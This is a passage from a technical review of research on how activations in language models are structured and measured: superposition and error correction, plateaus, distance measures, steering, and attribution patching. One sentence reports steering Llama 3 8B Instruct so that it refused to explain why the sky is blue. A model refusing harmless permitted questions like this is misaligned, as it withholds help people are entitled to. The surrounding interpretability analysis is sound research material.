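The number is not exact because the directions overlap. Suppose 20 features are present, and each one's direction has a dot product of 0.05 or −0.05 with the direction of an absent feature. If the signs are random, the reading for the absent feature will typically be about 0.22 away from zero. Researchers call this error "interference".

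A threshold can remove some of the interference. Hänni and colleagues study networks that compute whether two features are both present, which a single neuron can do with ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If both features are absent but interference makes each reading 0.2, the neuron outputs ReLU(−0.6) = 0, which is correct. But if one feature is present and the readings are 1.2 and 0.2, the neuron outputs 0.4 instead of 0, so the next layer receives a larger error than the 0.2 in each reading.

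Such errors can accumulate over many layers. Adler and Shavit (2024) write in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that this limited an earlier construction to a single layer, while their own removes the error and works at any depth. Hänni and colleagues instead insert extra layers that correct errors. They prove that a deep network of width d can then compute on roughly d^1.5 features at a time, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 10,000, this would be about a million features.

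The proofs show that error correction is sufficient for deep computation in superposition in idealised networks, where features are either present or absent. The claim that real language models need error correction is an inference from how interference accumulates.

If models do correct errors in this way, later layers should suppress small changes spread over many features and respond to a change concentrated on one. A commenter on Gurnee's post used this idea to explain the large effects of SAE errors. A random change would alter every feature's reading slightly, and thresholds would remove most of these changes, while an SAE error would change a few readings enough to pass the thresholds. Gurnee replied that reconstructions should then always have unusually large effects and random changes should all have similar effects, but the measured effects varied a lot.

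### Single directions and mixtures

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the theory by comparing single directions with mixtures of two. If the model has a separate threshold for each feature, a move split between two features should have to go further than a move along one before the output changes.

They used three kinds of candidate feature direction:

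- *Contrastive directions* are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". There were 33, covering 14 concepts such as gender and wealth, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages.
- *MELBO directions* come from a search for directions that change later activations as much as possible.
- *SAE latents* were the 33 most active features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B.

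The controls were isotropic random directions, the directions in which activations vary most (PCA directions), and averages of 30 differences between randomly paired activations. The last control solves much of the earlier baseline problem, because it differs from the contrastive directions only in lacking a consistent meaning.

For each pair of directions, the researchers made them perpendicular to each other and to the original activation. They then rotated the activation towards mixtures of the two and recorded the plateau-breaking angle for each mixture. Let x and y be the components of the move along the two directions when the plateau breaks, and let x₁ and y₁ be the distances at which each direction breaks it alone. The results fitted the curve

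(x/x₁)^p + (y/y₁)^p = 1,

which is known as a superellipse. With p = 2 it is an ordinary ellipse, and as p grows it bulges outwards towards a rectangle. Dividing by x₁ and y₁ means that p does not depend on how sensitive the model is to either direction. It measures only whether mixtures have to go further than the single directions would suggest.

If both directions break the plateau at the same distance when used alone, an equal mixture has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far. This factor is 1 for p = 2 and approaches 1.41 as p becomes very large. The last column below gives the extra distance that it implies for each mean p:

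| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra distance for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 1% |
| PCA | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | 1% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 1% |

The effect is small for a single pair. If two contrastive directions each break the plateau at 30 degrees, an equal mixture breaks it at about 32. If the same formula applied to mixtures of more directions, the effect would grow. With p = 2.42, an equal mixture of 100 such directions would have to go about 49% further than a single direction. This is an extrapolation, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested only pairs.

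The evidence is strongest for contrastive directions. Their mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across different layers, token positions, thresholds, text sources and response measures, and in all six models tested (from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Yi, Mistral and Aya families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters). When the researchers gradually turned the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The evidence is weaker for MELBO directions, whose interval almost reaches 2, and for SAE latents, which the researchers tested in only one model.

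They also checked the method on a 1,024-neuron toy network whose true features they knew. Each input contains two of the 4,096 to 16,384 possible features plus random noise, which the network has to remove. Each neuron applies the cube of the hyperbolic tangent, which shrinks small inputs far more than large ones. For example, it turns 0.1 into about 0.001, but 1 into about 0.44.

For the true feature directions, p was between 3 and 3.4. It fell towards 2 as the researchers turned the directions away from the true features, and was 2.3–2.6 at a cosine similarity of about 0.8. They therefore suggest that the value of about 2.3 in language models may be a lower bound on the value for the models' true features, since contrastive directions probably match those features only roughly. This is possible, but the toy network suppresses small signals by design, so the experiment shows that the method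 can detect error correction without measuring how much of it occurs in language models.

### What an exponent above 2 rules out

With p = 2, the response depends on a weighted sum of squares, which is a quadratic form vᵀAv. The pullback metric has this form too. If a single matrix A described both small and larger moves, the plateau boundary would be an ellipse in every plane through the starting activation.

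A quadratic form also can't single out an unlimited number of features. For example, if three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the squared components along them of any move of length 1 in the plane add up to 1.5. A response based on this sum would be the same in every direction in the plane, so none of the three features would stand out. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue more generally that a quadratic form in d dimensions has at most d independent directions with their own sensitivities, which is too few to single out all the features under superposition.

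A larger exponent p gives more weight to moves concentrated in a few features. A move of length 1 along one feature contributes 1 to the sum, whatever p is. If a move of the same length is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular features, each component is 0.1. With p = 2, the sum is 100 × 0.1² = 1, the same as for the single-feature move. With p = 3, it is 100 × 0.1³ = 0.1, so the model responds much less to the spread-out move.

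There is a gap in the step from p above 2 to "no quadratic form", however. An ellipse can be tilted, and a tilted ellipse bulges outwards in one quadrant and inwards in the next. Let Q be a quadratic form, and scale two directions e₁ and e₂ so that Q is 1 for each. Then

Q((e₁ + e₂)/√2) + Q((e₁ − e₂)/√2) = 2.

If Q is 0.9 for the sum, it must be 1.1 for the difference. Estimating p from the equal mixture alone gives about 2.4 for the sum and about 1.8 for the difference. Measuring only the sum can therefore make a quadratic form look like p > 2. The published sweeps cover only mixtures with positive amounts of both directions.

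Tilted ellipses are unlikely to explain the whole result. If the tilts were equally likely to go either way, about half the pairs would have p below 2 and the median would be close to 2, but the medians for the three kinds of candidate feature were 2.16 to 2.30. The tilts could still be systematic, for example because all the natural-language directions point away from English. Repeating the sweeps with one direction in each pair reversed could settle this. If p is above 2 for both the sum and the difference of the two directions, no single quadratic form can describe the boundary.

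### Explanations that do not need superposition

A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post objected that plateaus would exist even without superposition. The commenter assumed only that the model behaves correctly on ordinary text and that it reads information along particular directions. Under the first assumption, for example, the model should give the same answer to an exam question when different worked examples precede it, even though the activations differ slightly. Its output must therefore be stable around natural activations, but need not be stable around artificial ones. Under the second, a move along one of these directions changes the corresponding reading much more than a random move, which hardly changes any one reading.

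Heimersheim replied that this explains why to expect stability, but not how the network achieves it. When he perturbed activations at the twelfth layer instead of the second, natural and random activations no longer behaved differently. The stability therefore seems to arise between those layers, not in the final conversion of activations into probabilities, which might also have hidden the changes. He concluded that some form of error correction is still needed, though not necessarily the kind that superposition requires.

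It seems right to us that plateaus are evidence that later layers suppress some changes, but only weak evidence for superposition. Much of the evidence from p has the same limitation. A network with only two features, which are perpendicular and each have their own threshold of 1, has the largest possible p without any superposition. A move along either feature changes the output at a distance of 1, but an equal mixture has to go 1.41 before either component reaches its threshold. A p above 2 therefore supports thresholds for particular directions, but gives little information about how many features share the space.

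Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim concede that plateaus might reflect a general robustness that the model learns in training, perhaps in the form of broad attracting basins, rather than the correction of interference. They point out that even then, the difference between candidate features and controls would still show that the model treats some directions specially.

The other possibility is that natural activations lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that later layers move activations slightly off the surface back onto it. Feature directions could then differ from one part of the surface to another. A contrastive direction might have a large effect because it runs roughly along the surface, while a mixture of two such directions points off it. The control made from random differences does not rule this out, because an average of 30 unrelated differences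 may also point off the surface.

A high p does not establish that a direction is a feature, either. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

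## Comparisons of activations from real inputs: do neighbours behave alike?

When researchers cluster activations or look up nearest neighbours, every point they compare comes from a real text. This avoids one weakness of the perturbation experiments, which mostly tested points that no text produces. But researchers still have to choose a distance measure, and the two usual ones can depend almost entirely on a few coordinates.

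### A few coordinates can decide which activations look close

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is the sum of the terms u_i v_i / (‖u‖‖v‖) over all coordinates i. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two late layers of XLNet, an older language model with 768 dimensions, a single coordinate accounted for about 99% of the average cosine similarity. They call such coordinates "rogue dimensions". In XLNet's last layer, one rogue dimension averaged 180, while the other coordinates averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

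For example, the vectors (100, 3, 4) and (100, 4, −3) have a cosine similarity of 0.998, even though their last two coordinates form vectors at right angles to each other. If the average activation in this layer is (100, 0, 0), subtracting it from both vectors, which is called centring, reduces the cosine similarity to 0. The Euclidean distance stays at about 7.1, because subtracting the same vector from two points does not change the difference between them.

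Centring does not help if the large coordinate also varies a lot. The vectors (120, 3, 4) and (80, 4, −3) have a cosine similarity of 0.997 before centring and −0.94 after it, and the first coordinate determines most of both values. The Euclidean distance between the vectors is 40.6 with that coordinate and 7.1 without it. Standardising reduces this effect by dividing each centred coordinate by its standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 20, 4 and 4, the vectors become (1, 0.75, 1) and (−1, 1, −0.75), with a cosine similarity of −0.39. The first coordinate now has a similar weight to each of the other two, and in a real model it would be one of hundreds or thousands.

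Timkey and van Schijndel found both problems in trained models. They removed the coordinates that contributed most to cosine similarity and compared the similarity of the rest with the original. In layer 11 of BERT, with one of 768 coordinates removed, the new similarity explained only 5% of the variance in the original. In the last layer of GPT-2, with three removed, it explained 23%. Centring brought cosine similarities closer to human judgments of word similarity in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary too much. Standardising helped everywhere except in the early layers of BERT.

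High cosine similarities therefore mean little without a baseline. According to *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026), random pairs of sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.996 in GPT-2, so a pair with a similarity of 0.99 would be less alike than average.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the coordinates that strongly influence similarity also strongly affect the model's predictions. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured the change in predictions using KL divergence. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing these rogue dimensions barely changed the predictions. The gap between their influence on similarity and on predictions was smaller in BERT. The values of these coordinates depended strongly on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text, so an uncorrected nearest-neighbour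 search may group activations largely by punctuation and position.

### Large values that the model needs

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, describe a related phenomenon, using "activation" to mean a single number rather than a vector. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers at a layer were massive for a short text. The largest was about 2,600, while the median size was 0.2. The massive activations appeared in two fixed coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They therefore distort only comparisons that involve these few positions, whereas rogue dimensions affect comparisons between most tokens. The vectors at any two first tokens will look almost parallel, whatever the words are.

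Setting the four numbers to zero at one layer lowered the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69.0% to 36.8%. Replacing them with their averages over 100 texts left it at 68.9%. Accuracy therefore depends on these numbers but hardly depends on how they vary between texts, so a coordinate can be essential to the model without helping to show whether two inputs are alike.

Massive activations also occur in newer models. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace them to one coordinate of a particular MLP's input. When that coordinate passes a certain value, the MLP's output becomes massive. Some models may not depend on these activations, since *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites later work in which suppressing them did not harm every model.

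### No rescaling is neutral

Standardising gives every coordinate equal weight, but later layers may not. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that an invertible linear map can change the cosine similarities between vectors without changing the information they contain.

The function a model computes does not determine how similar its keys are. For example, suppose we change the weights of an attention head in GPT-2 to multiply the first coordinate of every key by ten and divide the first coordinate of every query by ten. Every dot product between a query and a key stays exactly the same, so the model's output does too. But two keys that were (1, 1) and (1, −1), at right angles, become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

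*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a different inner product because a shared dominant direction made unrelated names and concepts look similar. Under the new inner product, the angles between them are about 90 degrees. This is sensible for unrelated items, but many inner products could achieve it, and it doesn't show that the model weights directions this way. The pullback metric is better justified for questions about behaviour because it weights each direction by its effect on the output.

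### What neighbours have in common at each layer

Two activations can be neighbours at one layer and far apart at another. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues measured this in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) using neighbourhood overlap, the share of an item's k nearest neighbours that two layers have in common, averaged over all items. They studied transformers trained on proteins and on images, and represented each protein or image by its average activation over all positions.

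In the first 40% of the protein models' layers, about half of each protein's neighbours changed from one layer to the next. In the middle of the larger models, more than 90% stayed the same, and near the end they changed again. Valeriani and colleagues also checked whether neighbours, excluding close relatives, belonged to the same superfamily, a group of proteins that share an ancestor but can have very different sequences. About 80% of the ten nearest neighbours came from the same superfamily in the middle layers, but only about 40% did in the last hidden layer. Their results for text were preliminary. In Llama 2 70B, neighbouring sentences were most likely to share a positive or negative sentiment at an intermediate layer.

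A text's nearest neighbours can also change completely between layers of a language model. In one example from *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025), a text's nearest neighbours at layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B included none of its nearest neighbours at layer 30. Most of the layer 30 neighbours were also nearest neighbours at a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, so they were not arbitrary. This is only one text, and the paper does not explain what the neighbours have in common.

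Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, followed single tokens through two models that generate text, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and two that read text in both directions. They measured how well each token's nearest neighbours within the same document at one layer predicted its neighbours at another. In the two generating models, neighbourhoods gradually diverged from those at the first layer. Articles, pronouns and prepositions changed their neighbours most, while proper nouns largely kept theirs. A simple classifier could use this pattern to tell function words from content words with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 59.3% when the researchers shuffled each token's measurements.

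Vallisa and colleagues say the change in function words occurs because the model can only resolve their grammatical relations after processing the word they belong to, which usually comes later. This cannot be the whole explanation for a model that generates text, because the activation at "the" never receives information from the noun that follows. That activation may instead move towards those of tokens after which the model predicts similar words. This would fit their remark that the last layer of such models represents the upcoming token more than the current one.

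*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* provides more direct evidence on when information about the next token appears. For each layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained an affine map that turns the activation into a prediction. At the start of the network, the map's top choice matched the model's final prediction at about 20% of positions, rising to 35% over roughly the first fifth of the layers. Applying the model's own output matrix directly to the same activations revealed almost nothing until the last fifth of the layers.

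Earlier work that Lombardo and colleagues cite found that a map restricted to 3–10% of the dimensions predicts about as well as an unrestricted one. That is about 120 to 410 dimensions in a model with 4,096. The distance between two activations over all 4,096 dimensions can therefore be large or small for reasons that have little to do with the next token. The closest pairs at an early layer will often share a word, while the closest pairs near the output are more likely to share a prediction.

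It also matters whether the neighbours come from the same text. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) used distances between neighbouring activations to estimate the number of independent directions in which a prompt's activations vary. Shuffling the prompt's tokens raised this number, whereas it had lowered the number in earlier research that compared the last tokens of different prompts. Findings about neighbours within a document, such as those of Vallisa and colleagues, may therefore not apply to the usual nearest-neighbour search, which compares many documents.

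### Why different prompts have different activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely have different activations at the last position. They fix the prompts and treat the model's weights as the variable. The squared distance between the two activations is then a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. For example, if a model had a single weight w and its activations for two prompts were 2w and w², they would coincide only at w = 0 and w = 2, and a randomly chosen w would almost surely be neither.

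The remaining step is to find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, one can switch off the layers so that only the embedding and the position remain. If they differ earlier, one can set an attention head to attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ and copy the token from that position.

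A trained model's weights are not random, so the proof also has to cover training. Each step of gradient descent is a real-analytic map of the weights. Outside a set of measure zero, it can't flatten a region of possible weights that has volume into one that has none. Training for any finite number of steps therefore has probability zero of moving the weights onto the exceptional set. The result does not cover deliberate constructions, such as giving two tokens identical embeddings.

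Nikolaou and colleagues then searched for collisions, which they defined as activations less than 10⁻⁶ apart. They took 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia, code and other sources and compared all 5 billion pairs. They found none. The smallest distances in four of the models were:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
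| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The increase with depth may not mean that later layers separate the prompts better, because activations also tend to grow longer with depth. In another test, every token in the vocabulary was appended to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B, and again none collided.

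Randomly sampled prompts are unlikely to include the hardest cases, such as long runs of the same digit, where the difference between two activations can shrink to the limit of numerical precision. But the evidence is convincing for ordinary text.

They also built an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the activations at one layer. It recovers the tokens in order, trying candidates for each one until the resulting activation matches. On GPT-2 small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long. However, it needs the activations at all positions. Recovering a whole prompt from the activation at the last position alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

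### Different activations do not imply different behaviour

The theorem gives no minimum distance between two activations, and no minimum effect of that distance on the output. For example, if the activations of two prompts differ in only one coordinate, and the next layer multiplies that coordinate by 10⁻⁹, the predictions will be practically identical.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* extends the result to outputs, but this changes little, because probabilities of 0.7 and 0.700000001 also count as different. Two paraphrases of a question can have distinct activations and distinct probabilities but still get the same answer every time.

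Small distances also do not guarantee similar behaviour, even at the end of the network. After the final normalisation, the score of "yes" minus the score of "no" is the dot product of the activation with the difference between two rows of the output matrix. Suppose this difference has length 2, and "yes" leads by 2 for one prompt while "no" leads by 2 for another. The score difference changes by 4 between the prompts, so the activations could be only 2 apart. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, normalised activations have length 64 (if the learned gain is 1), so the angle between them could be as small as 1.8 degrees. Their cosine similarity would then be 0.9995, yet the model would favour opposite answers, each time giving the favoured word 88% of the two words' combined probability.

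At the start of the network, two activations can be identical and still lead to opposite answers. Before the first attention block, the prompts "The bridge is open. Is the bridge open? Answer:" and "The bridge is shut. Is the bridge open? Answer:" have the same activation at the last position, because it depends only on the token there and its position. A model that answers both correctly must use attention to get the difference from the other positions.

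### Swapping an activation for its neighbour

A direct test would replace an activation h with its nearest neighbour h′ from another text and measure the KL divergence between the original and new predictions. Because the swap keeps the context fixed, researchers should compare the result with the divergence between the two texts' own predictions. For the bridge prompts, a swap before the first block would not change the prediction, even though the two prompts have opposite answers. After the last attention block, the context no longer affects the prediction, so swapping the activations would swap the answers.

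Repeating the swap at every layer would show where the information that decides the answer moves into the last position. A small KL divergence after an early swap would be weak evidence that the model processes the two texts similarly, because the rest of the text could still determine the answer. The same result after the last attention block would be conclusive for the next token, because the last position can no longer receive information from the rest of the text.

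The test also needs a baseline of equally long changes that resemble differences between real activations. If switching to the neighbour changes the prediction as much as these do, the neighbour is close to the original activation but its effect on the prediction is no more similar than its distance would suggest.

The interpolation experiments of Janiak and colleagues come close to this test, since each path ends with one prompt's activation fully replaced by another's. But they paired unrelated prompts instead of nearest neighbours, and they plotted only relative distances. The absolute distances for their 1,000 pairs would show whether pairs with closer activations also have closer outputs. If they do, this would support nearest-neighbour explanations, at least after the first layer.

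A harder test would use pairs of prompts that differ in one decisive detail, such as a negation or a digit. The Python functions with and without a syntax error would be suitable. One could compare the distances between activations in pairs where the answer changed and pairs where it did not. If the distances were similar, distance would be a poor guide to whether the model had noticed the error.

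### What clusters and probes license

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as the topic of a text, from an activation. If it works on new texts, the activations contain information about the label. A cluster of activations that share a label is evidence for the same conclusion, but neither result shows that later layers use the information.

For example, suppose activations have two coordinates, and the later layers use only the first. The second is 1 for texts about animals and 0 for others. A probe on the second coordinate would identify animal texts perfectly, and the activations would form two clean clusters, but changing that coordinate would never change the output. The rogue dimensions in GPT-2's last layer come close to this, since they clearly distinguish full stops and first tokens but hardly affect the predictions.

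Injectivity makes the presence of information in an activation even less remarkable. If the last activation almost surely determines the whole prompt, it contains every property of the prompt, including ones the model never uses. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a probe's failure therefore does not mean the information is missing. A sufficiently powerful probe could find any property of the prompt, but a linear probe's success is more informative, because it shows that a later layer could read the information with a single matrix multiplication.

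Even then, the probe may compute part of the prediction itself. Lombardo and colleagues trained maps that predicted the model's eventual choice from the earliest layers at a fifth of positions. At some of these positions, the map may have learned to predict the next token from the current one alone, as it can with "York" after "New". The model may reach the same prediction later through a different computation.

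Another weakness of clusters is that their members usually come from different texts. Two activations may both be correctly labelled "question about a bridge" but lead to opposite answers, because attention retrieves "open" in one text and "shut" in the other. The choice of layer also matters. In the protein models, superfamilies were easiest to recognise from neighbours in the middle layers, but this doesn't show how the last layers turn those activations into predictions.

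A probe's weights are also a different kind of object from a change to an activation, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) explains. Researchers often treat them as interchangeable because both are lists of d numbers. If we multiply one coordinate of all activations by 10, a change of 1 in that coordinate becomes a change of 10, but the probe's weight for that coordinate must be ten times smaller to give the same reading. Rotating all activations, or rescaling them uniformly, preserves the cosine similarity between a probe's weights and a change. Adding the weights to an activation as if they were a change requires a stronger assumption, because even uniform rescaling alters the effect of adding them.

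It helps to check a geometric finding against the next computation that reads the activations. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) does this for the last hidden layer, on the grounds that a hidden layer "is only meaningful relative to what reads it". It divides the differences between activations into parts due to the word, its part of speech and the interaction of the two, then repeats the measurement on the token scores. The share due to the interaction changed by at most 0.045, while part of speech accounted for a larger share of the differences in the scores than in the activations. This check requires only one matrix at the last layer, but at earlier layers many blocks read the same activation, and each may weight its coordinates differently.

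## Evidence from interventions: steering, patching and linear estimates

If later layers responded the same way to an added vector at every activation, a single steering vector of fixed length would work about equally well on all of them. Finlayson and colleagues tested whether adjusting the length for each activation helps, using a vector meant to make Llama 3.1 8B continue English text in Chinese.

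### Steering from English to Chinese

They averaged the activations at layer 16 over Wikipedia documents in each language and subtracted the English average from the Chinese one. Adding this difference to an activation from English text often makes the model predict a Chinese character next. They compared four ways of choosing the strength, which is the number that multiplies the vector:

- *Untuned* steering adds the difference as it is.
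- *Tuned* steering uses one strength for all activations, chosen to minimise non-Chinese predictions on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia.
- *Adaptive* steering measures how fast the output of the next few layers moves along the steering direction, and places each activation at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin.
- *Oracle* steering picks the best strength for each activation by looking at the model's actual predictions, which gives an upper bound.

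The tests used 10,000 new tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web text. The table shows how often the most probable next token was Chinese or belonged to another script. The remaining predictions were tokens that belong to no particular language, such as punctuation.

| Strength | Wikipedia: non-Chinese | Wikipedia: Chinese | Web text: non-Chinese | Web text: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
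| Untuned | 17.16% | 59.23% | 18.74% | 58.61% |
| Tuned | 11.18% | 68.07% | 8.18% | 74.81% |
| Adaptive | 10.55% | 69.10% | 6.61% | 77.94% |
| Oracle | 4.43% | 79.13% | 3.92% | 82.36% |

Plateaus would explain why a fixed steering strength fails for some activations. For example, one activation might enter the Chinese basin after moving 6 units along the steering direction and leave it after 14, while another enters at 15 and leaves at 24. No single strength works for both, because these ranges don't overlap. A strength of 10 leaves the second activation in the English basin, and a strength of 20 moves the first past the Chinese basin.

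Undershooting would also happen without plateaus. The model picks the most probable token, so even if the scores changed steadily, some activations would need a larger push than others before a Chinese token became the most probable. Steady changes would not explain overshooting, because if Chinese tokens gained on the others at a steady rate, a stronger push would never cause a failure. Finlayson and colleagues do not report how many failures were of each kind.

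Plateaus also help explain why the adaptive method improves so little on the tuned one. If every point in the Chinese basin leads to a Chinese token, an activation doesn't have to land at the centre, and a well-chosen fixed strength already succeeds for most activations. On web text, tuning the fixed strength removed more than half of the non-Chinese predictions, and the adaptive method then removed about a fifth of the rest. Some activations, mainly in the middle of a word, did not lead to Chinese at any strength, so even the oracle did not remove every non-Chinese prediction. The adaptive method closed 37% of the gap in non-Chinese predictions between tuned and oracle steering on web text, but only 9% on Wikipedia.

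Finlayson and colleagues take the larger gain on web text as a sign that aiming for basins generalises better than using a fixed strength. We are less sure, since the tuned strength also did better on web text than on Wikipedia, where they had tuned it. The comparison also lacks an important control, a strength proportional to the activation's length. The same vector rotates a short activation further than a long one, so this control might improve steering about as much without measuring basins. We therefore see the result as moderate evidence that basins matter for steering. The experiment also tested only the script of the next token, not whether the Chinese text made sense.

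In a second demonstration, they asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and moved only the activation at the first token of its response into a basin associated with refusals. The model refused to answer, and the activations at later tokens tended to fall in the refusal basin without further steering. This may be partly because each generated token becomes context for the next, so a response that begins like a refusal is likely to continue as one.

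### Estimating the effect of a patch from a gradient

Researchers often test which parts of a model matter for a task by patching one component at a time. They replace its activation with the one from another prompt and measure the change in a score M, such as the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Each component needs its own run of the model. In AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons for a single 1,024-token prompt in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, counting each neuron once per token position.

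Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a linear estimate. If a is the original activation and δ is the difference between the replacement and a, then

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ,

where ∇M(a) is the gradient of the score at a. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at once. But the formula assumes that the local map at a still holds at a + δ. If a lies on a plateau and a + δ lies beyond its boundary, the gradient at a is close to zero and the estimate misses the jump.

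Saturated attention causes the same error. When a head chooses between two tokens, the weight on the first is a sigmoid function of the score gap Δ. Suppose Δ is −8 on the original prompt and the replacement query raises it to +4. The weight then rises from 0.0003 to 0.982, a change of about 0.98. The slope at −8 is 0.000335, so the linear estimate of the change is 12 × 0.000335, or about 0.004. This is about 1/240 of the actual change.

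The estimate can also be too large. If Δ rises from 0, where the slope is 0.25, to 12, the estimated change in the weight is 3. The actual change is about 0.5, because the weight starts at 0.5 and cannot exceed 1.

Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching greatly underestimated the effects of many components in Pythia-12B. Many of these were queries and keys whose replacement changed an attention weight considerably, as one would expect from saturation. Their fix computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the later steps. If the score M rises by 5 per unit of attention weight in the example above, the ordinary estimate is 0.02 and the fixed one is 4.9, which is correct. The fix takes less compute than two additional runs of the model.

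They also found that the linear estimate can fail, even without flat stretches, when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose that a component raises the score by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. If the linear estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −4.95, the estimated total is only 0.05. To avoid this, they repeat the estimate with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, and average the absolute values of the results.

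### Correcting for curvature

An estimate that recomputes the attention weights could still miss the boundaries of plateaus that come from other parts of the network. Shinkle and Heimersheim traced plateaus in GPT-2 Large to MLPs acting over many layers. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, also found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the computation downstream of the component. The curvature of that whole downstream computation was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated.

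A second-order estimate adds the next term of the Taylor series, ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M at a. This takes one more backward pass. In the sigmoid example, the extra term raises the estimate from 0.004 to 0.028, still about 35 times too small. Like the slope, the curvature at the starting point doesn't predict a distant jump well. A better version divides the move into several steps and measures the slope and curvature at the start of each. With five steps, the estimate is 1.03, within 5% of the true value.

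The results in language models were mixed. In the name task, the model has to complete a text such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary", and the patches come from a prompt with different names. In the factual task, they come from a prompt with one random token. The errors below are averages for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

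| Model and task | Gradient only | With curvature, one step | With curvature, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. On the factual task, even five steps left most of the error. The sum must approach the true effect of the patch with enough steps, so five may have been too few because the score changes in stretches narrow enough to fall between them, though Zhang and Wang did not test this.

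They also propose a warning sign, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the linear estimate. This ratio is about 6 in the sigmoid example, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3. In GPT-2, it flagged an attention head in layer 4 that ranked 7th by true effect but only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved the head up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much.

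The correction fails when the starting point is on an exactly flat stretch. The function ReLU(x − 3) rises from 0 to 2 between x = 0 and x = 5, but its slope and curvature at 0 are both zero, so both estimates are zero. Smooth activation functions avoid exact zeros, but their tails can still be too flat to predict changes further along. Zhang and Wang mention a newer method that uses a few exact patching measurements to learn the estimates' systematic errors. This seems promising because it does not rely only on derivatives at the starting point.

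An inaccurate gradient estimate can still help choose which components to test first. Kramár and colleagues rank components by attribution patching, then patch the highest-ranked ones exactly. This removes false positives with little computation, but they may never test a component that the estimate ranks low.

### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

An exact patch can mislead in a different way if it replaces only part of an activation. To replace the part along a unit vector v, researchers take the activation h on one prompt and h′ on another, and compute

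h + (v · h′ − v · h)v.

The patched activation matches h′ along v and h in all directions orthogonal to v, so it may be an activation that no prompt produces. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a common way to find v. It uses gradient descent to search for a direction such that replacing h's component along it with that of h′ makes the model produce the output expected for the other prompt.

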